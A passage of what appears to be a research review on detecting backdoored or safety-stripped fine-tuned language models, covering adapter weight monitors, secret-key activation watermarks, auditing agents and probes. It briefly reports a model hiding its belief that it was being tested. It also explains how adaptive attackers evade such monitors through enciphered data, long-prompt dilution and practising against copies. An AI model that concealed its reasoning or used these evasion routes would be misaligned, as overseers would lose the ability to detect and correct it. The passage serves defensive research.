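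The unlearning results range from 36% to 95%, so a deliberate change from training is not always easy to see. Zhong and Raghunathan also removed questions about the unlearned topic from the calibration conversations, which a defender can do only if they already know the topic.

This matters for models that have stopped refusing altogether, which the published tests did not include. A secret trigger stands out because it almost never occurs in ordinary traffic, but dangerous requests do occur there. If a defender calibrates WeightWatch on a model that has already lost its refusals, some of those requests will help set the normal range, and later ones may fall inside it. The backdoor results are therefore better evidence about hidden exceptions to a safeguard than about the loss of the whole safeguard.

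Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to find out what developers had trained three public models to do. They ran a million conversations through each model and had another language model summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, several summaries mentioned emoji, and the model used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 6% for Llama.

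But Zhong and Raghunathan found little trace of some training. In samples of the fine-tuning data for the third model, OLMo, between 1.7% and 3.7% of examples concerned politics, yet none of the summaries of the directions mentioned politics. They suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. The top 20 directions, or short summaries of them, may also leave out part of what a model learns.

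### Reading the purpose of training from an adapter

Repository operators would prefer to judge an adapter without running it. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether they could tell what an adapter was trained to do from its weights alone. Paul wrote down the hypotheses and success criteria before making the adapters.

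All 38 adapters were for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy, meaning Paul trained them on answers that human raters had preferred. Paul trained fourteen more with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Paul reversed the pairs, so eight learned to favour the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Paul calculated another ten from the model's activations, without training, and the last four came from a pilot study.

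Paul described each adapter by the size, shape and direction of its update in every layer. Shape means how evenly the update's strength is spread over its singular vectors. For example, updates with singular values (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have size √16 = 4, but the first acts along one direction and the second along four. One measure of shape is the stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²/σ₁², which is 1 for the first update and 4 for the second. To describe direction, Paul computed the cosine between each adapter's strongest singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter.

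A simple classifier separated the healthy adapters from the harmful or unhelpful ones with an AUC of 1.00. It also separated the two kinds of DPO adapter from each other with an AUC of 1.00, though the test sets had only two to five adapters per class.

Comparing the two groups of DPO adapters is more informative than comparing either with the healthy adapters, because the DPO groups shared the same method and settings and differed only in the data. The healthy adapters came from ordinary supervised training, so a classifier could have separated them from the DPO adapters by recognising the training method, without detecting anything about safety. A healthy group trained with DPO on the original, unreversed pairs would have shown whether it did, but the study did not include one.

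Direction was by far the most useful of the three kinds of measurement. Size mostly reflected how long training lasted. In the pilot study, an adapter trained for 600 steps to favour harmful answers showed the largest change in behaviour, yet its overall size and shape were within 4% of the healthy average. Only the pattern across layers separated it from the healthy adapters. A monitor that reduced each adapter to a few overall averages would probably have judged it healthy.

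Paul then tested the classifier on the adapters made by calculation, and the AUC fell to 0.00. The classifier scored each of these adapters lower than every DPO adapter. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO is reliable only for DPO, and that a practical system would need a separate detector for each training method plus a fallback for unknown ones.

However, at every strength Paul tried, the calculated adapters made the model repeat the same tokens instead of producing coherent text. An automatic safety classifier labelled almost all of this output unsafe, but GPT-4o judged none of 300 responses harmful. The 0.00 shows that the detector can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of update, but not that a working unsafe model would pass, because these adapters destroyed the model and would be useless to an attacker.

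Paul also compared the classifier's scores with behaviour. On 330 harmful requests, healthy adapters complied 11.2% of the time on average, adapters trained towards harmful answers 26.6%, and adapters trained towards unhelpful answers 15.3%. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the weight score and harmful compliance was 0.72.

This correlation mainly reflects the difference between two groups, since nearly all healthy adapters scored close to 0.001 and nearly all DPO adapters close to 0.999. The unhelpful adapters also scored close to 0.999, although they complied only slightly more often than healthy ones. If the purpose is to detect lost safeguards, flagging them is close to a false positive.

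Among the adapters trained towards harmful answers, ranking by the size of the update almost perfectly matched ranking by harmful compliance, with a correlation of about 0.99. A defender who knows what kind of training took place could therefore use size to help judge how serious the problem is. The correlation comes from eight adapters, and Paul describes it as exploratory.

### Two backdoor detectors with opposite signals

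Two other 2026 studies also tried to detect bad adapters without running them. Both reported perfect separation, but they used different properties of the weights.

In February, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues started from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, linking one trigger to one response, and should therefore concentrate an update in a few directions. They used adapters that changed the four attention matrices of a single layer. For each matrix they computed five numbers:

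- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update
- the share of the total strength in the strongest direction, σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used a simple classifier to combine the resulting 20 numbers, training one for each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). They trained each one on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Every classifier was 100% accurate on 50 new adapters of each kind. Individually, the two measures of size were the weakest, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The share in the strongest direction had average AUCs between 0.75 and 0.83.

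In May, Lelle (2026) reported almost the reverse in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter, which labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The backdoor made the filter label an attack as harmless when the prompt began with a particular phrase. The adapters changed seven matrices in every layer, 196 in total.

Lelle's best statistic was the standard deviation, across all 196 matrices, of the size of each matrix's update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. It separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones with an AUC of 1.000, but the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Measures of how much a single direction dominated had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing, although one entropy measure reached 0.917.

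The adapters' different designs may explain the disagreement. When Lelle replaced the output of certain MLP matrices with that of a clean adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Doing the same for one of the attention matrices never brought it below 47%. Lelle's backdoor therefore depended mainly on those MLP matrices, which the February adapters did not change. Both studies can be right about their own adapters, but if they are, no single property marks a backdoored update.

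Lelle's further tests support this more cautious reading. On Qwen 2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the AUC of the best statistic fell from 1.000 to about 0.65, and no other statistic Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The AUC fell because random variation between training runs obscured the backdoor's effect. The backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation in the larger one.

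On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic was again close to useless, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the updates perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. With so few adapters, a meaningless statistic would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten.

Thresholds did not carry over between adapters of different rank either. The threshold that Lelle set at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easier to fix, because adapter files normally include their rank and a defender can set a threshold for each rank. A test that ran the adapters on a range of possible trigger phrases transferred better between models, but it failed when none of the phrases resembled the real trigger.

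Neither study tested the loss of refusals. The backdoors in the February study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made a model produce a fixed output, and Lelle's disabled a narrow security filter. The February study also used the same two triggers for training and testing, while Lelle used one task and one dataset and did not vary which matrices the adapters changed. A defender screening a public repository would face adapters that differ in trigger, task, training data and altered matrices all at once.

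### Whether hiding a trace has a price

The evidence so far comes from people who were not trying to hide anything, and it shows that traces are common when someone trains a model in a familiar way. Detecting an adaptive attacker would require traces that are impossible, or at least difficult, to avoid.

None of this work demonstrates that. Zhong and Raghunathan state that their method is "not adversarially robust". They mention one possible way to evade it, but think a simple check on the update's size could detect this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call robustness against fully adaptive attacks an open problem, but they expect that an attacker who made the update look more ordinary would also weaken the backdoor.

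That expectation is the most promising form of the view, because it doesn't require every unsafe model to trigger the monitor. To test it, researchers would have to make the update look more and more ordinary and measure, at each stage, how much harmful behaviour and general ability remained. They would also need to check whether gradual drift in directions the monitor doesn't track can remove safeguards.

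The evidence so far is only indirect. Among Paul's adapters trained towards harmful answers, those with smaller updates showed lower harmful compliance, as one would expect if hiding an update weakened its effect. Lelle's low-rank results also fit this pattern. At rank 8, with 25 poisoned training examples, the backdoor worked only about half the time, compared with every time at rank 16, yet the weight statistic still separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones.

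Lelle's comparison of model sizes is less encouraging, because the backdoor was easier to plant in the larger model and its trace was harder to find. Fifteen poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked 31% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter one. Two models from one family can't establish a trend, but most widely used models are larger than either.

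## The view that the defender can hold an advantage in information and access

An attacker who can hide a trace still needs a way to check that it is hidden. Some researchers therefore accept that an unsafe model could pass their monitor, and try to stop attackers from finding out which models would. This removes the first of the three conditions for a successful attack, that the attacker can evaluate the monitor or a good copy of it. Defenders can do this by building a secret into the monitor or by using evidence that attackers cannot see.

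### A monitor with a secret key

Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent will learn how a system works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883, the system's security should depend only on a secret key. Aremu and colleagues apply this principle to a model's activations in a method they call activation watermarking.

An ordinary probe has no such secret, because anyone who fits another probe to similar data will find much the same direction. With activation watermarking, the provider instead picks a direction at random and trains the model to move its activations along it when a response breaks the rules:

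1. The provider uses the secret key to draw a random vector k, with as many entries as the activations at a chosen layer.
2. It fine-tunes the model on responses labelled harmful or harmless, so that activations point towards k in harmful responses and away from k in harmless ones.
3. While the model is in use, the provider computes the cosine similarity between k and the activation for each token of a response. It averages these cosines, giving later tokens more weight.
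4. If the average exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The training in step 2 minimises one of two sums over the tokens t of each response:

Harmful response: Σ (KL_t − λ·m_t·c_t)

Harmless response: Σ (KL_t + λ·m_t·c_t)

Here c_t is the cosine between k and the activation for token t. Training raises this cosine in harmful responses, where the term has a minus sign, and lowers it in harmless ones, where the sign is plus. KL_t measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, so including it discourages changes to what the model writes. The constant λ sets the watermark's strength. The weight m_t rises from 0 to 1 over the response because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on.

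The watermark slightly reduced the model's abilities. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, on a programming test.

### Why a guessed key is little use

An attacker who knows the method can watermark their own copy of the original model with their own key and practise on it. This helps only if their direction is close to the provider's, which is very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions.

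To see why, take two random directions in d dimensions and give both of them length 1. Turn the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine between the two is then simply the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's d entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

1/√d

Aremu and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose activations have 3,584 entries. At that size, a random guess has a typical cosine of 1/√3,584, or about 0.017. A guess would reach a cosine of 0.1, six times the typical value, about twice in a billion tries.

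Suppose the attacker lowers the activation's cosine with their own key by 0.5 and changes nothing else. Its cosine with the provider's key would typically change by 0.5 × 0.017, or less than 0.01, and would be as likely to rise as to fall.

Because random directions are almost perpendicular to each other, a provider can also use many of them at once. Aremu and colleagues taught a model private details about 20 fictional people and gave each person a separate direction. When the model disclosed a person's details, the direction with the strongest cosine was that person's 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

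### How much the key helped

The attackers in these tests wrote prompts and did no fine-tuning. Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and with two text classifiers. They set every monitor to a 1% false-positive rate.

Against four families of non-adaptive attack, the watermark missed between 34% and 68% of harmful responses. It did better than the other monitors on three of the families, but on the fourth it missed 46% while the ordinary probe missed 33%.

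They then made one of the four attacks adaptive by letting the attacker practise on a copy of the monitor. For the watermark, the copy had a different key. For the ordinary probe, it was a second, independently trained probe, and for the text classifiers, it was a smaller classifier related to one of them.

| Monitor | Harmful responses missed, attack without a copy | Harmful responses missed, attack practised on a copy |
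|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The practised attack evaded each monitor that had no key at least 79% of the time, and it evaded the watermark less than half as often. The ordinary probe's results fit the theory well. A second probe finds nearly the same direction as the first, so practising on the second helped the attacker considerably.

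The watermark's results are harder to explain, because practising on a useless copy should have left the evasion rate at 68%, but it fell to 37%. The text classifiers also missed fewer of the practised attacks. One possible reason is that Aremu and colleagues selected the prompts for the two columns in different ways, so the rates may not be directly comparable. Another is that the adaptive search was weak.

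An attacker who knew these results would skip the practice and use the ordinary attack, so 68% is the safer estimate of how often this attack gets past the watermark. The watermark still improves on the other monitors, each of which missed at least 88% in one column or the other.

The 37% is an average over pairs of different keys, with rates ranging from 24% to 59%. Aremu and colleagues believe that the attacks that still succeed produce responses with a weak watermark under any key. If so, keeping the key secret gives no protection against them, because an attacker could look for such responses using their own keys. Aremu and colleagues tested this by searching for prompts that evaded four keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 prompts did, and six of those 16 (38%) also evaded a fifth key. That rate is no better than the rate from practising on one key, but with so few prompts the true rate could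 be from 18% to 61%.

All these results assume that the attacker never learns whether the deployed monitor raised an alarm. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor.

### Fine-tuning a watermarked model

Aremu and colleagues did not test whether the watermark survives fine-tuning by a customer. It may not, because the provider adds the watermark by fine-tuning, and nothing in a customer's training objective would preserve it, just as nothing there preserves refusals. A customer could weaken the watermark without knowing the key or even that the watermark exists.

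The provider could at least check whether this had happened. It holds the key, so it could run labelled harmful responses through the customer's model and see whether the cosines still rise. This would work even if the model refused to write such responses itself, because the provider would supply the text.

The provider could also add the watermark after the customer's training. This took about four hours on one GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model, so repeating it for every customer would be expensive. The second round of training would also have to preserve the improvements the customer had paid for. It would link the watermark only to the kinds of harm in the provider's labelled examples, so the watermark might not appear in harmful answers that the customer had taught the model to give in a code.

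The results are even less informative about open-weight models, because the attacker in these tests could prompt the watermarked model but never had its weights.

### What a fine-tuning provider can see

A company that hosts fine-tuning has advantages over its customer that don't depend on a key. It has the training data, the models before and after fine-tuning, a record of the training run, and the activations from every later conversation. The customer knows the data and can query both models through the service, but can't see their weights or activations.

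The auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built uses little of this advantage, but tests of it show how much the training data help. The agent, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful models and five harmless ones, each 20 times with each set of tools. A content filter that checked training examples one at a time would have passed all eight harmful datasets.

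| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

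Questioning the models without seeing the training data was almost useless, because several of the harmful models behaved normally unless the user knew what to ask. With the data, the agent could form a theory about what the customer was trying to do and adapt the safety test to check it. Small differences in the table mean little, however. The agent appeared to do slightly worse when it could question the models as well as see the data, but this is probably noise.

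With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight kinds of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on a dataset with no visible sign of harm, where reading the data gave it little evidence.

More tools also led the agent to give some harmless models higher risk scores. One of these, which Egler and colleagues had trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently or usefully. They acknowledge that a strong auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model too.

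Combining audits helped a great deal with false alarms. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to another agent, which could investigate further before deciding. Using only the training data and questions, this method caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

These rates are far too low to stop someone who can keep trying. If each job had an independent 56.2% chance of being caught, at least one of three attempts would get through about 82% of the time. The provider can suspend a customer after the first detection, so that the second attempt requires a new account. But if the provider rejects a job, the customer learns that the monitor flagged it and can adjust the next one. A monitor that silently alerts the provider's staff would reveal less to the customer, but the model would stay in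 use while they investigate.

A customer could also rehearse much of this audit, because Egler and colleagues have published the agent, and its tools require only the training data and the ability to question the models. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They suggest giving future agents access to probes and to comparisons of the two models' internals. A customer without the weights would find those checks much harder to rehearse.

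### A probe for enciphered training data

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested an activation-based defence against customers who encipher harmful training data so that content filters don't recognise it.

They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, some on harmless datasets and others on harmful data in various ciphers. They then trained one linear probe on the activations of eight of these models, four harmless and four harmful. A provider couldn't expect to know every customer's cipher in advance, so they also tested the probe on models with three ciphers that were not in its training data.

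| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught, four familiar ciphers | Harmful prompts caught, three new ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% for each | 96.8–99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Separate language model | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| OpenAI's content filter | 0% for each | 0–0.2% |

"Familiar" applies only to the probe, but the two language models also had an advantage, because their instructions told them to look for enciphered messages and included examples.

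Training a probe on several fine-tuned models seems important. A probe trained only on harmful requests in plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it greatly. This suggests that a provider can prepare a probe for models it hasn't seen, without refitting the probe for every customer, as long as the provider has made some similar models itself.

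The false-positive rate is less clear. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on seven models with harmless fine-tuning, but those tests included both plainly harmful and ordinary requests, so the accuracy figure combines misses and false alarms. Youstra and colleagues describe the false-positive rates only as "low to moderate".

The tests of the enciphered models also included no harmless prompts. A probe that recognised enciphered text, whatever its content, would have scored just as well. Such a probe might still be useful to a provider, since few honest customers need to teach a model a cipher. But it would detect one method of attack rather than the loss of safeguards, and it could miss a customer who used a different method.

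Youstra and colleagues also tested how many separate directions in the activations a probe could use to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, removed the direction it had used, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this 500 times. Each of the first 100 directions separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, and performance stayed above chance until about the 300th.

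A provider might be able to exploit this by choosing some of the directions in secret. An attacker who evaded one probe would not necessarily evade the others. However, enciphered prompts probably differ from ordinary ones in many ways unrelated to harm, which could also explain why so many directions worked. Youstra and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, so there is no direct evidence of how much protection the extra directions would give.

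### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has the kind of advantage this view relies on, because users of Google's Gemini models cannot see the weights or the probes that monitor the models. But Kramár and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's probes could fail even when nobody was trying to exploit their design.

The main problem was long inputs. An ordinary linear probe missed 13.7% of short prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. It missed 99.1% of similar requests placed among large amounts of harmless code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The probe averages its scores over all tokens, so the harmless ones outweigh the harmful ones. If 1,000 harmful tokens score 5 each and 899,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

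Training a more complex probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, but took 22 times the computing resources. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that respond to the most suspicious part of a prompt. The one they selected for further tests computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest. Trained only on shorter prompts, it missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

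Looking for the most suspicious part also risks false alarms, because a longer prompt has more harmless passages that could score highly. One design that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to look for cyberattacks, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. One such combination had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these error rates are very uncertain.

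These miss rates partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the thresholds. Because attacks are rare, they counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A provider that cared more about misses could lower the thresholds and accept more false alarms.

They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. This is evidence against the idea that hiding a monitor is enough to protect it, but not against secret keys, which their probes did not use. They did not test models that customers had fine-tuned, where the activations might have drifted as well.

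Anthropic is also relying more on activations. Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that use only text may miss more. One alternative is to translate activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that contains more information about the activation.

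Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate test, auditing agents using the method could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. That could help a repository of open models, which usually has the weights but not the data. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

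Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a different kind of monitor, in which Claude gives a short assessment of a conversation's safety after each of its responses (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

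Self-assessment would be riskier on a model fine-tuned by a customer, because the training would also change the assessor. Youstra and colleagues call this kind of monitoring untrusted for that reason, though it performed fairly well in their tests. The customers in those tests had not tried to train the model to give false assessments.

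## Can safeguards be lost without moving in the directions a weight check watches?

A weight check works only if removing safeguards moves the weights in directions that the defender is watching, and training might remove them by moving the weights in other directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the closely related question of why fine-tuning on harmless data damages safeguards that seem unrelated to it. They argue that training can start by moving the weights at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still curve into them later. This weakens the case for some weight checks and somewhat strengthens it for others.

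### Which directions matter for safety

Springer and colleagues measure a safeguard by how probable the model makes the right responses to a set of safety-related prompts. The loss, Δu, is the fall in the average log-probability of those responses after fine-tuning. For small changes to the weights,

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in all the weights, written as one long vector, and F is the Fisher information matrix. F is the average of ggᵀ over many safety prompts x and responses y sampled from the original model, where g is the gradient of log π_θ(y | x) with respect to the weights. For any direction v of length 1, vᵀFv measures how sharply the model's responses to these prompts change when the weights move along v.

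The eigenvectors of F are directions whose effects on the loss add up, and each eigenvalue is the loss's sensitivity to movement in one direction. If two directions have sensitivities of 1,000 and 0.1, moving 0.01 along the first raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.05, the same as moving a hundred times as far along the second. The alignment-sensitive subspace consists of the d directions with the largest eigenvalues.

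A random update would almost entirely miss this d-dimensional subspace. In a model with n weights, the share of the update's squared length that falls inside the subspace averages d/n. If d = 100 and n = 8 billion, that is 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, or a cosine of about 0.0001 between the update and the subspace. Fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safeguards, which would hardly ever happen if it behaved like a random update, so Springer and colleagues looked for something in the training process that pushes the weights into the subspace.

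### How training can curve into them

Their explanation requires three things to be true, which they collectively call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training, and let ∇g be the matrix that describes how g changes as the weights move.

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
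2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of g inside the sensitive subspace is no longer than a small number ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns in a way that pulls them into the subspace. Formally, ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace.

After training for a time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² ∇g g + terms of order t³

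where θ* stands for the original weights. The first term adds almost nothing inside the subspace, because of initial orthogonality. Curvature coupling means that the second adds at least ½γt², once F has weighted it. The loss is half the square of this movement, so it should be at least about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply that bound by 16.

An invented model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero, the safeguard is sensitive only to y, and fine-tuning minimises L = −x − xy. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training begins by changing only x. But the gradient for y is −x, so y starts to move too once x has changed. Between times 0.1 and 0.2, x doubles from about 0.1 to 0.2, while y quadruples from about 0.005 to 0.02. The safety loss is proportional to y², so it becomes about 16 times as large.

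### How far the theory holds

Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under these conditions, so their claim depends on how realistic the conditions are. The most important condition is curvature coupling, which they did not measure because calculating ∇g for a large model takes too much compute.

The proof also doesn't establish growth with the fourth power of time, though such growth is plausible. The formula for Δu omits terms of order t³, which are larger than t⁴ for small t (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1) and could therefore cancel the growth. In the ideal case, where F gives the first gradient no weight, the cubic term must vanish, because the loss cannot be negative and a cubic would be negative on one side of zero. Even then, the proof omits other fourth-order terms.

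The lower bound also does not cover the start of training, when the small leftover part of the first gradient, of size ε, can outweigh the curvature. Later, the sensitive directions may rotate as the weights change, and Springer and colleagues show that the result then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

Their main derivation assumes that the original model is already perfect on the safety prompts, though they show that a weaker assumption about the local shape of the loss is enough. The derivation also treats training as a smooth flow along the exact gradient. Real training takes separate, noisy steps, which the optimiser usually rescales, so t is not simply the number of steps.

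Low-rank sensitivity is the only condition they tested directly. They estimated F separately for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Some of this concentration was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. They also didn't compare F with a matrix built from ordinary text, so the dominant directions may not be specific to safety.

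### The first gradient and the finished update

The theory undermines checks made only at the start of training. A provider might compute the direction in which a customer's data would first push the weights, and accept the job if it avoids the sensitive directions. In the two-weight example, this check would have found nothing, because the first gradient has no y component. Defences that identify the sensitive directions once and stop training from moving the weights along them have a similar weakness if those directions rotate.

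A check on the finished update would detect the 0.02 change in y, whatever the first gradient looked like. More generally, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ approximately equals the safety loss, so if the approximation holds, a model can't lose much safety while this number stays near zero. The theory therefore supports checking the total movement, weighting each direction by its sensitivity.

The approximation is reliable only for small changes, and F reflects only the kinds of prompt the defender used to build it. A model that still refuses ordinary dangerous requests, but complies when a prompt contains a secret trigger, could have a very low loss on the defender's prompts. The loss could also produce false positives, because it counts any change to the responses. Teaching a model to refuse more politely would raise the loss without making the model less safe.

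### Testing the Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested a check of this kind, the Overlap Score. For each weight matrix, they compressed the update ΔW to a vector p of 4,096 numbers, in the same way as the gradients, and computed

Overlap Score = pᵀ F p

They present the score as a way to predict damage in advance. Calculating it requires the finished update, so it can predict damage only after training, though before anyone tests the model's behaviour.

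They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Three datasets were benign: dialogue summaries, 100 random instructions from the public Alpaca collection, and 100 school mathematics problems. Three others looked less dangerous than they were. Two contained bad medical or risky financial advice, and the third contained 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because training on them damages safeguards. The seventh was openly harmful. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

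| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
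| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Openly harmful | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

When all the weights were trained, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the openly harmful data and the two sets of bad advice than for the benign data. This is a success for the idea, since a filter looking for dangerous requests could easily let bad financial advice through.

The score did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the benign data, although those examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples from the same collection. Springer and colleagues suggest that compression noise or the variety of the examples could explain this. The score missed the dataset that most resembled a deliberate attack with innocent-looking data, even though nobody had chosen the examples to avoid detection by the score.

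Another problem with the score is that, on Qwen, it seems to have tracked the kind of data better than the damage the data did. The mathematics problems raised harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 for openly harmful data, yet Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of the benign datasets as substantially lower.

With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, and an F computed on the original model describes these poorly. This is a serious limitation because people often share fine-tuned models as LoRA adapters, and the two most harmful models in the table came from LoRA training.

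### Why a check needs both a share and an amount

Cosine similarity measures how closely an update aligns with a watched direction, but not how far the weights moved. Suppose one update has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the watched direction, while another has length 20 and a cosine of 0.05. The first moves the weights 0.5 along that direction, and the second moves them 1.0. A check that flags cosines above 0.2 would catch the first update and miss the second, even though the second moves the weights twice as far along the watched direction.

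The same thing happens in the two-weight example. Between times 0.1 and 0.2, the share of the movement along y only doubles, from about 0.05 to 0.1, while the safety loss grows 16-fold. If the rest of the update grows, the share can even fall while the danger stays the same.

The amount of an update that lies along a watched direction can also mislead on its own, because long training on harmless data produces a large update, and some of it will lie along almost any direction the defender chooses. If the share of the update along that direction is far above chance, that is better evidence that the training pushed towards it specifically. The amount therefore helps to estimate the damage, while the share helps to explain it. This fits the results for Paul's adapters, where direction distinguished the types of training and size tracked how harmful the adapters of one type were.

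### Scoring training examples by drift

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* measures how much movement a model's weights accumulate along "danger" and "safety" directions when it is fine-tuned on harmless instructions. The researchers obtained the danger directions by training the same starting model on 3,000 harmful examples and taking the resulting weight update. They took the safety direction from the update produced by DPO training that favoured safer answers.

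Movement along the danger directions rose throughout training in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero or slightly below. On Qwen3-8B, the first 6 units of movement lowered a safety score only from about 5 to 4. The score then fell below 1, even though movement was slowing.

The formula with F predicts that the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance the weights move, but here it grew faster than that. Training Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples from Alpaca moved the weights about 8 units and lowered the safety score from about 5 to 3.8. Training on 50,000 examples moved them about 12 units and lowered the score from the same starting score to −0.3. The larger movement lowered the score more than four times as much, whereas a quadratic formula would predict 2.25 times. The comparison is rough because the safety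 score comes from a reward model and not from log-probabilities. Still, it suggests that heavy fine-tuning can take a model beyond the region where the formula is accurate.

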